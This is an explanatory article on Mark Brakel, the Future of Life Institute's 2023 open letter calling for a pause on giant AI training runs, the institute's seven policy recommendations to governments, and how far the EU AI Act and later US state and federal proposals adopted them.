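# Mark Brakel and the 2023 AI pause letter: taking its aims to policymakers

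## The pause letter, Mark Brakel and the EU law under negotiation

Mark Brakel is a Dutch former diplomat who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technology, especially artificial intelligence. In its March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, FLI asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Brakel signed the letter, defended it in public and took its aims to governments. He already knew the European Union's legislators well. They were midway through writing the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, and had not yet settled what to do about models like GPT-4.

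### What FLI asked of the laboratories

Training gives a model its abilities by running very large amounts of data through it on specialised chips. A company can keep selling a finished model while it trains the next. FLI wanted to pause only the largest training runs. In the *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, the institute ruled out any ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market, and described its targets as "a very small pool of actors". It wanted companies to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust, and to step back from a race towards larger models whose makers could neither see how they worked nor predict what they would be able to do.

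The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". FLI wanted them all included because it believed that the heads of the laboratories would welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training. It thought a public promise from all of them at once would relieve that pressure, which a laboratory that stopped alone would still face. FLI therefore said that if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

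It was less clear how anyone would tell whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the day the news broke that FLI had defined neither power nor a method of verification. In its FAQ, FLI proposed to measure power by compute, the computing power that a developer uses to train or run a model. FLI argued that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for the power of the resulting model. A pause could then apply to every run above some threshold. But FLI gave no figure, and a threshold at GPT-4's level would have been hard to set because OpenAI had broken with custom by withholding details of the model, as Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, complained that same week.

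The laboratories and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a severe standard borrowed from the criminal courts. In a footnote, FLI cited a milder precedent, a principle of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which requires only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

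Developers were also to help policymakers build up the public side:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling synthetic material from real
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm
- public money for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

FLI conceded in the FAQ that all this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the six months would bring coordination among the companies and some political will for the rest. Two weeks after the letter became public, FLI turned much of this agenda into seven recommendations to governments.

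To justify the pause, FLI asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood information channels with propaganda. It argued that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of compute. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now."

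FLI argued that a halt was possible because society had already "hit pause" in other fields, including human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos, sperm and eggs. In the FAQ, it also cited the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists had already stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At Asilomar, scientists and government experts prohibited some of that work and agreed rules for the rest. FLI wanted AI to follow the same sequence, with a halt first and rules afterwards.

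### Release and signatures

FLI dates the letter 22 March 2023, but the public learned of it about a week later. Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) and Kahn's report are both dated 29 March. FLI had meant to hold the text under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media too early, and people maliciously added names to the list of signatories before the institute was ready to publish widely. FLI said it had since improved its checks, and it vouched for the signatories at the top of the list.

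The signature totals are therefore uncertain. Reuters counted more than 1,000 signatories on 29 March and Kahn more than 1,100. Two days later Akhil put the figure at over 30,000, but the Future of Life Institute's PDF of the letter, created on 5 May, gives 27,565. The institute did not explain the drop. It may have removed names that failed its checks, or the March figure may have included people it had not yet checked. The online count has since reached 31,810.

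The best-known signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed, as did three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and presumably one of the "key actors". Nobody in FLI's sample of prominent signatories listed OpenAI as an employer. FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

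The sample also includes "Mark Brakel, Director of Policy, Future of Life Institute", so he signed the letter. In its account of the drafting, however, FLI credits only "FLI staff" and does not identify him as the author.

### FLI and Brakel before the letter

FLI was founded in 2014. Its co-founders include Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who is also its president, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It makes grants, runs educational projects and lobbies governments. In 2017 it produced the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for the field, and it has campaigned for years for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

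FLI's European work began with Brakel. He joined in May 2021, and the Brussels office opened in the middle of that year, just as debate on the AI Act began, according to NEWS.am's retelling of a Politico report. In a January 2022 recruitment post, Brakel, the Director of European Policy, and Risto Uuk, the policy researcher, introduced themselves as FLI's entire EU team. Their two priorities were to reduce the risk, including the existential risk, from increasingly powerful AI and to regulate lethal autonomous weapons.

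Brakel's background is in diplomacy rather than computer science. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, international relations at Johns Hopkins University, and Arabic in Beirut, Damascus and Tunis. He worked on Middle East policy for the Dutch government in The Hague and served at its embassy in Iraq, where he helped develop an entrepreneurship programme for young Iraqis, according to AIDAQ's speaker biography, *Mark Brakel*. He has also stood for the Dutch parliament.

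By late 2022 Brakel's team had three members. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a centre-right member of the European Parliament who was working on the Act, described them to Politico as pragmatic and expert, if sometimes too worried about the technology. At the time, Brakel presented AI safety as a current problem as much as a future one. He cited plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot, and warned that the harm might grow as systems became more powerful.

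At that point he was still director of European policy. He had the wider post of Director of Policy at FLI by 31 March 2023, when Akhil's newsletter went out, in the week the letter became news. He still had that title in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025), a contributor's biography. He is now Global Director of Policy and leads FLI's advocacy worldwide, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Mark Brakel* page.

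### The AI Act in March 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of an EU law of this kind. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each decide what they want to change. Negotiators for all three institutions then settle the final text in private talks called trilogues.

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft set out to address the risks of "specific uses of AI" (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2021) and sorted those uses into four levels of risk. Orssich (2021), a Commission official, gave examples in a slide presentation that June, and the European Parliament gave examples for the lowest level in its summary of the draft.

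| Level of risk | Examples | What the draft meant for them |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring (rating people by their conduct) | A ban |
| High | Recruitment software, medical devices | Permission, if the system met set requirements and passed an assessment before sale |
| Limited | Bots that a user might take for a person | Permission, with a duty to inform people |
| Minimal | Spam filters, AI-enabled video games | No restrictions |

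The requirements for high-risk systems covered data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. Most of the work of meeting them fell to the provider, which in EU law is the company that builds an AI system and places it on the market. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, though in early 2023 the Council still called it the "user". If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and the employer who buys it is the deployer.

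The scheme works well enough for a program that only ranks job applicants. But a customer could use GPT-4 to build either a recruitment tool or a spam filter, which are at opposite ends of the permitted range in the Commission's table, and the model itself had no risk level. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, traces this "poor fit" to EU product liability law, which is built on the assumption that a product has a single, well-defined purpose. Two days after the letter became public, Madiega (2023), in *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, told members of the Parliament that scientists had warned that the EU would, as a result, regulate particular applications but not the models beneath them.

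Lawmakers called such models either "general-purpose AI" or "foundation models". People can use general-purpose AI for, or adapt it to, many distinct tasks, including some that its makers did not specifically build it for. A foundation model is a general model on which other companies build their products. The Parliament came to prefer the term "foundation model" during 2023. According to Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*, the Parliament's committees defined it as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Madiega treated the two terms as equivalent.

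He also described these models as a new wave of "artificial general intelligence", which can be confusing because the phrase usually refers to something more ambitious. In the FAQ, FLI used it for systems that could compete with the best humans at almost any task. MediaLaws' *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation in the AI* distinguishes general-purpose AI from artificial general intelligence. The difference matters for the letter because FLI feared where the race might lead, but its benchmark, GPT-4, was general-purpose AI that businesses were already buying.

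The Commission had written no specific rules for general-purpose AI. The Council added some when it adopted its position on 6 December 2022. According to a Council of the EU press release, certain high-risk requirements would also apply to general-purpose systems that became part of high-risk ones. But a later legal act would first have to specify how, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Critics found the Council's definition too vague and feared the legal burden on open-source projects, according to Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023). The definition also still depended on what the provider intended a system to do, which was what made general models hard to classify.

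The Council's text also excluded AI systems whose sole purpose was research and development. Such a law would probably have had little effect on a laboratory still training a model it had not yet offered to anyone, and training was what FLI wanted companies to pause. Even a strict AI Act would have governed what companies sold and how customers used it, without imposing a moratorium on training.

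The Parliament had not yet adopted a position. Two members, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, led its work on the law as rapporteurs. IAPP's *Co-rapporteurs circulate latest AI Act compromises* (2023) reports that in late February they were still circulating compromise texts on prohibited practices, high-risk obligations and enforcement. They presented their proposals on general-purpose AI on 14 March, eight days before the date on FLI's letter. The Parliament did not vote until June, and the trilogue could not begin before that vote.

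FLI had been pressing for such rules for a year by then. In March 2022 Tegmark told a parliamentary hearing, by video link, that general-purpose systems should have to meet the Act's standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). The draft then under discussion would have exempted them. When the pause letter came out, the Council had fixed its negotiating position but the Parliament was still drafting, so a lobbyist could still change the text there. On 17 April a dozen members of the Parliament working on the Act answered FLI with their own open letter, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

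## What FLI asked governments to do in April 2023

FLI set out its seven recommendations in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a fourteen-page policy brief that it published on 12 April and revised a week later. It offered them "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call" for a pause, and a government could have adopted every one while OpenAI and its rivals went on training.

FLI argued that companies were developing AI at breakneck speed while governments moved slowly, and that a pause would give governments time by "hold[ing] the moving target still". As in the FAQ, it admitted that governments might need more than six months to do everything it asked, but thought they could at least lay the foundations. This was a large concession, since the AI Act was already two years in the making. FLI also tied the end of the pause to the laboratories' safety protocols, not to the passage of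 any law, so the pause could easily have ended before the rules were ready.

None of the seven recommendations is the government moratorium that FLI had called for as a fallback in its letter. Only the second, on computing power, would clearly have applied to a model before its maker had finished training it.

FLI names only itself as the author on its web page for *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023). Brakel was FLI's director of policy at the time, but that does not prove he wrote the brief. His name does appear on the cover of *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the institute prepared for the Bletchley Park meeting that November.

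### Audit and certification

FLI began with audits because nobody can list in advance what customers will do with a general-purpose model, and because such models often have abilities that their makers did not expect. The draft AI Act already required assessments of high-risk systems, but an independent body had to carry out only some of them. The United States had only a voluntary framework, and FLI complained that it let a company "accept" the risks it created for everybody else.

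FLI wanted legislatures around the world to require an independent audit and a certificate before a company deployed a powerful system. Accredited auditors would test, among other things, whether people could turn the system into a weapon and whether it behaved unethically. The requirement would cover any model that was general-purpose, took a large amount of compute to train, or was meant for uses likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Read literally, it would have applied to a small general-purpose model from a university as well as to GPT-4.

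The standard for a certificate was less strict than the one in the letter, in which FLI wanted systems to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. To get a certificate, a developer would have to show that it had taken "appropriate measures" against risk, disclosed any remaining risks "deemed tolerable", and made a plan to limit the harm from them. FLI did not say who would decide what was tolerable. It named several research benchmarks that auditors might use, but did not set a pass mark for any of them.

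A certificate before deployment also comes too late to stop a dangerous training run. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, addressed this problem six months later in his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023) to the US Senate. He wanted auditors to examine a developer's safety and security protocols before training began. Until adequate protocols existed, he wanted the government to refuse any licence for systems that people could not control.

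The American law closest to FLI's first recommendation is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

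But the auditor does not certify a model before its release. The developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of catastrophe. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on having, publishing and following that framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Act's resemblance to FLI's proposal is not evidence that FLI influenced it. Morrison Foerster notes that the Act largely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires an audit.

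Congress may still override state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would pre-empt them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, which is closer to what FLI had asked for (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That draft would also override state AI laws.

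### Access to computing power

The second recommendation is based on FLI's earlier claim that training compute is a good proxy for a model's power. In the brief, FLI claimed that compute is also a good proxy for the size of the risks. It argued that governments can monitor compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms because the supply chain for advanced chips is highly centralised.

To illustrate the scale, FLI printed an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI. He estimated that OpenAI used about 700% more compute to train GPT-4 than Google had used for the next closest model, Minerva, and 7,000% more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. That means GPT-4 took about 8 times as much compute as Minerva and 71 times as much as GPT-3.

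FLI's scheme had several parts:

- A laboratory that wanted a large amount of specialised compute would first have to complete a risk assessment, with a detailed plan for reducing the risks, including those that arise when other companies build on the model.
- Governments would monitor how data centres in their territory used compute.
- Chip makers would install firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, that could alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs.
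- Suppliers would make know-your-customer checks, which means finding out who their customers are and what they do with the product. Laboratories would check their own customers, while cloud companies and large sellers of computing hardware would check the laboratories.

FLI wanted the last of these because the United States already required licences to export advanced chips, but only to certain destinations. The licences gave the government no information about a company that assembled a large cluster inside the United States. Chinese companies had also avoided the controls by renting compute from cloud providers.

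FLI made access to large amounts of compute conditional on the "completion" of a risk assessment. It did not say that a regulator had to approve the result, although its reference to "unauthorized" runs implies that somebody would have to. It also did not say how much compute counted as large.

For the firmware, FLI cited a design from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* by the Harvard researcher Shavit (2023). In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the neural network in its memory, and the developer keeps a record of the whole training run. Inspectors later examine a sample of chips and check that the recorded training would have produced their snapshots. Governments also track chips from the factory so that nobody can hide a stock of them.

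Shavit's design would let inspectors discover within a few months that a company had broken a rule. It would not alert a regulator during the training run, which is what FLI proposed. Shavit also warned that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. He called his work a high-level design and listed problems that researchers still had to solve.

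Three years later, Ansari (2026) rated twenty possible controls in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and concluded that chips that securely count their own operations still needed research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to do this work, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. The simpler parts of FLI's scheme are more feasible. Cloud companies already keep billing and usage records that reveal large training runs, and software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to hide it. Know-your-customer checks are fairly simple for one provider, but a customer it turns away can split the work among several others.

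Even perfect monitoring would help only if training compute remained a good indicator of how dangerous a model is. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must need large clusters that governments can monitor, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Developers could break the first condition by spreading a training run across many small sites. FLI conceded that better chips and algorithms would lower the cost of training, but expected the most powerful models to remain too expensive for all but the richest developers. That may well be true of the leading models at any given time, but it does not help with the second condition, because a model as capable as last year's leader keeps getting cheaper to train and will eventually fall below any fixed threshold.

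Developers have also found ways to get more out of a model after training, such as letting it reason for longer, having it attempt a problem many times, or giving it tools and memory so that it can work as an agent. In a second paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass. The same ability might take only 10^24, a hundredth as much, in a model that does more computing when it answers. A regulator watching only for training runs above 10^26 would miss the second model. Ansari still thinks training compute is useful as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, but that regulation should not rely on it alone.

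Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts the literature into three camps, which favour the thresholds, reject them, or accept them only alongside other measures of risk. The third position seems the most reasonable. FLI's first recommendation would have supplied some of those other measures, since auditors would have tested a model's capabilities as well as asking how much compute went into it.

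President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. Ansari found that regulators in all three jurisdictions have depended on developers' own figures.

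Illinois comes closest to putting a condition on training. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, from January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and a company can file one without assessing any risk.

### National agencies

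FLI recommended that every country establish an AI agency, because somebody in government would have to set the thresholds and read the assessments. It also wanted the agencies to gather expertise in one place, avoid a patchwork of rules, and eventually coordinate through an international body.

FLI took its blueprint from the economist Anton Korinek's *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, which Brookings published in December 2021. Korinek was writing about the United States, and his main example was the system that chose posts for Facebook users' feeds. He argued that it was very good at keeping people engaged, at the expense of much else that society values. He proposed a federal "AI Control Council" that could decide which advanced systems it oversaw, order assessments of their effects, conduct its own audits, act against the risks it found, and publish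 the lessons.

Korinek would have let the council choose systems by their compute, the size of their neural network or the number of people they reached. FLI kept this flexibility, which partly makes up for the weakness of compute as a measure, since an agency could take on a model that used little compute but reached many people. Korinek also planned for overlap with existing regulators. If a self-driving car crashed, for example, the road safety agency would stay in charge and the council would only advise. The council would step in where a harm was new or fell under several agencies. FLI left this division of labour out of its summary, although a country that followed its advice would have to settle it early.

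FLI added its own recommendation that the agencies require records of AI safety incidents, such as a facial recognition system causing the arrest of an innocent person. Illinois has adopted a much narrower version and assigned it to its existing emergency management agency. The Illinois Act requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The term covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, but not a wrongful arrest of the kind FLI described.

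### Liability for harm

While an agency acts for the public in general, FLI's fourth recommendation was meant to give injured people a legal claim of their own, and to make developers more careful by making harm expensive. FLI thought the number of parties involved would make it hard for courts to decide who was responsible. A developer may not understand how its own system works, the system may change after it is sold, and a customer may connect it to other online services.

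FLI wanted legislators to apply strict liability, at a minimum, to developers of general-purpose AI and of systems likely to serve critical functions. If a clinic's chatbot, built on another company's general-purpose model, recommended a dose that injured a patient, ordinary fault rules would require the patient to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Under strict liability, the patient would still have to prove the injury and its cause, but not carelessness, and the developer would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

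It also recommended joint and several liability for developers and deployers. The patient could then claim the full sum from either the developer or the clinic, and those two would divide the cost between them. This would apply only where the developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised the deployment, so a developer would not share liability in this way with a stranger who ran a leaked copy.

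FLI's reasoning does not quite match its remedy, strict liability. It wrote that the law should impose a cost for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes a fault rule, whereas strict liability also applies to developers who were diligent. There is a good argument for strict liability when outsiders cannot see inside a system and would struggle to prove what its developer did wrong, but FLI did not make that argument in full. It also wanted developers to answer for harm to "communities, and society" without saying who would sue or how a court would calculate damages.

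The EU has since moved away from special liability rules for AI, and the Commission has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022. The directive would have lowered the burden of proof for claimants, let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence, and in some cases presumed that the AI system had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Developers could have rebutted this presumption, as Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* explains, so even this proposal fell well short of strict liability.

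In February 2025 the Commission signalled that it would drop the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. The formal notice followed on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The EU does have a new general product liability law, published in November 2024. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for software as well as physical goods, but the claimant has to show that the product was defective.

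The Illinois Act gives injured people no right to sue under it, as Morrison Foerster points out, and leaves enforcement to the state. The Senate draft that Stan described would create a duty of care for AI companies. Liability under such a duty normally depends on whether a company behaved reasonably, so this too would probably be a fault rule.

### Watermarks for leaked models

In early March 2023, someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had made available only to selected users. Anyone could then copy it. When FLI published the brief, Meta still did not know who had leaked it. FLI thought companies might have too little incentive to protect their models, and recommended that governments require developers to watermark them.

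A model watermark identifies the model itself, whereas the watermarks in the pause letter were meant to help people recognise synthetic text and images. FLI cited *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020), which describes two main methods. A developer can write a hidden string of bits into the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but needs access to those parameters to read it back. Alternatively, the developer can train the model to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs, then test a suspect model without access to its parameters by submitting those inputs and checking for the same answers.

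FLI claimed that watermarking "provides effective protection against stealing", but Boenisch, its own source, wrote that watermarks "cannot prevent theft, but only detect it afterwards". They might deter a user who fears being identified, but they cannot retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Tracing the leak is also harder than FLI implied. If every copy of LLaMA had carried the same mark, the mark would have shown only that the leaked model was LLaMA, which nobody doubted. To find the leaker, Meta would have needed to put a different mark in each copy it gave out. Boenisch found just two schemes of this kind that developers could check with a set of trigger inputs, and researchers had tested most watermarking methods only on small collections of images. Even a unique mark would have identified only the copy, so if a hacker had stolen the model from an honest university,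 the mark would have led Meta to the university.

Researchers have since extended parameter watermarks to large language models and designed them to survive common changes such as further training, according to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025). But further training and filtering can still weaken marks that rely on secret inputs, as *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) explains. Researchers were still studying separate marks for each customer in November 2026, when *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) appeared.

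A legal duty to watermark would therefore have helped some investigations but prevented few leaks. Better security addresses leaks more directly. By October 2023 Tegmark was asking the Senate for mandatory cybersecurity standards for developers, and his recommendations did not include model watermarks.

### Safety research, provenance and loyalty

FLI's sixth recommendation was to spend more public money on technical safety research. Private investors had put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022, while only about 100 people worldwide worked full time on making it safe, according to an estimate FLI took from *Time* magazine. FLI acknowledged in a footnote that the estimate was probably a lower bound. It also complained that companies had been cutting their responsible-AI teams, and that none of the AI institutes funded by the US National Science Foundation worked specifically on large-scale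 risks from powerful systems.

FLI wanted governments to fund work on three problems: making AI systems follow their designers' intentions, making them reliable in unexpected conditions, and making their reasoning intelligible to people. It did not say how much governments should spend overall, but it wanted at least 25% of the resources of any national AI laboratories they built to go to safety projects. Experts in Britain and the United States were then proposing such laboratories to give researchers shared computing power and data.

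The last recommendation covers products already in use. Criminals were using synthetic voices to defraud families, and chatbots were presenting invented facts as true. FLI asked governments to fund research and standards on provenance, so that a reasonable person could tell whether a picture or text was synthetic and whether anyone had altered it. It also wanted every country to require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. California already had such a law, the draft AI Act contained a similar duty, and almost all governments had accepted the principle in a non-binding UNESCO agreement.

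At a minimum, FLI wanted companies to tell users about their AI systems' conflicts of interest. For example, an assistant that books flights might favour one airline because the airline pays its developer, and the customer would have no way of knowing. Ideally, FLI wanted the law to require the system to put the user's interests first.

FLI proposed the strictest rule for professionals such as lawyers and financial advisers, who already owe their clients loyalty and care. An adviser who relied on AI would be responsible for any breach of these duties unless they could show "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the system met the same standard as a human. FLI had applied the same test to the world's most powerful models in the pause letter, and this proposal extended it to software such as tools that help people choose a pension.

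## From the letter to the EU AI Act and the AI safety summits

Twelve members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter on 17 April 2023 with a joint statement, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. They included the AI Act's two rapporteurs, Tudorache and Benifei, and eight "shadow" rapporteurs, who follow a draft law for their political groups. The signatories belonged to five groups, from the Greens to the conservatives, so the statement was a fair guide to what the Parliament might accept.

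They shared "some of the concerns" in the letter but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements", which they did not identify. They also endorsed its "core message", that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". This was a generous reading, since the letter asked laboratories to stop training. The statement did not call for a pause in training, though it said recent progress had prompted the members "to pause and reflect on our work".

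Instead, they promised rules for foundation models within the AI Act. They called on Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They urged companies to be more open with regulators and to keep control of what they were building. The promise of rules was a small concession to FLI, because the two rapporteurs had already proposed some before the letter.

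### Requests that predate the letter

FLI had also asked for such rules well before the letter. Its first position paper on the draft Act appeared on 4 August 2021. FLI's page for the paper lists the institute as the author (*FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, 2021), but a reading note on the version sent to the Commission lists Brakel (*FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, Brakel, 2021). In the paper, FLI warned that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3" and asked the EU to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, instead of a few stated purposes.

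By March 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had turned this into draft articles. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), which gives Brakel's email address as the contact, called for the same technical standards that Tegmark urged on the Parliament that month. It also called for pre-sale assessments to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to check products against EU law.

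The letter therefore cannot have prompted FLI's main requests on the AI Act or the Parliament's interest in them. At most it made lawmakers more willing to listen. ChatGPT, which came out four months before the letter, would have had the same effect.

### The July 2023 position paper

In July, a month after the Parliament's vote, Brakel and Uuk (2023) used *FLI Position Paper* to set out the institute's requests for the trilogue. They did not mention a pause, and even advised Europe on how to catch up with its rivals by investing in computing power, data and talent. They argued that strict rules would not prevent this, citing commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year. This was sensible lobbying, since none of the three institutions had proposed a moratorium, but it is hard to reconcile with the letter's plea to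 step back from a race.

Brakel and Uuk first asked for one broad definition of general-purpose AI that would include open-source systems. The Parliament had written special duties for foundation models, but Brakel and Uuk feared that a company could avoid these by selling only a finished product and refusing to let smaller European firms build on its model. They wanted the definition to cover systems that act and plan as well as those that generate text, and pointed to chemists who had adapted a language model to synthesise molecules.

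They then proposed a new clause, Article 28b.5, on know-your-customer checks. A provider would have to find out how its customers intended to use and modify a system, and check regularly that they were using it as declared. If it found a risk, it would have to ask the customer to change course, restrict or withdraw access, or take other suitable action. Brakel and Uuk thought the burden would be light because the checks would probably apply to a select number of customers. But they justified the checks by the "innumerable" uses that customers would find, and checking only a few customers would miss many of those uses. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download also has no list of customers to check.

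FLI had also proposed in its April brief that cloud companies check the laboratories. Brakel and Uuk left out this proposal and every other control on access to computing power.

Brakel and Uuk repeated FLI's 2022 request on audits. The Council would have let providers of general-purpose AI assess themselves, a procedure known as internal control. Brakel and Uuk instead wanted a notified body to examine the providers' documents and quality management. They also repeated the April brief's call for a certificate before deployment.

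The Council had added an exemption for any provider that excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. Brakel and Uuk wanted to delete the exemption because a large company could use it to escape its duties by adding a sentence to its instructions. Its smaller customers would then have to meet the requirements alone.

Finally, they backed the Parliament's proposal for an AI Office and asked that it be independent. Approved researchers would get access to advanced models. Developers would have to tell the office their release plans for systems still under development, which was the closest these proposals came to supervising a model before it was finished.

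### The rules the EU adopted

In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models from the Act and relying on codes of conduct instead. FLI replied in an unsigned article, *Protect the EU AI Act*. It argued that choices made during training affect every product built on a model, and that the makers of those products cannot repair the model's flaws. It also pointed out that companies can leave a voluntary code, as X had left the EU's code on disinformation. The negotiators kept binding rules, although providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance.

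The Act became law in 2024. Its main rules for general-purpose AI models are in Articles 51 to 55. Under Article 53, a provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties. Article 54 requires most providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

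Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control, one of FLI's main fears in the letter, among these risks. Under Article 51, the law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes this threshold or the provider learns that it will. A company may therefore have to report a model it is still training, but it does not need permission to continue.

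| Request by Brakel and Uuk | Result in the adopted Act |
|---|---|
| One broad definition | Mostly granted. One definition covers all general-purpose models, but the strictest duties depend on systemic risk. |
| Know-your-customer checks | Refused. Providers must give their customers information, but have no general duty to investigate them. |
| Assessment by a notified body | Refused. Providers test their own models, and the Commission may evaluate them. |
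| No opt-out for disclaiming high-risk uses | Granted for models. Under Article 25, the provider of a finished system can still avoid helping a customer who turns it into a high-risk one, if it has clearly ruled out that change. |
| An independent AI Office | Partly granted. The office exists, but it is part of the Commission. |

The duties on models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These powers provide some of the outside scrutiny that Brakel and Uuk wanted, but only when the Commission chooses to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI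 Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

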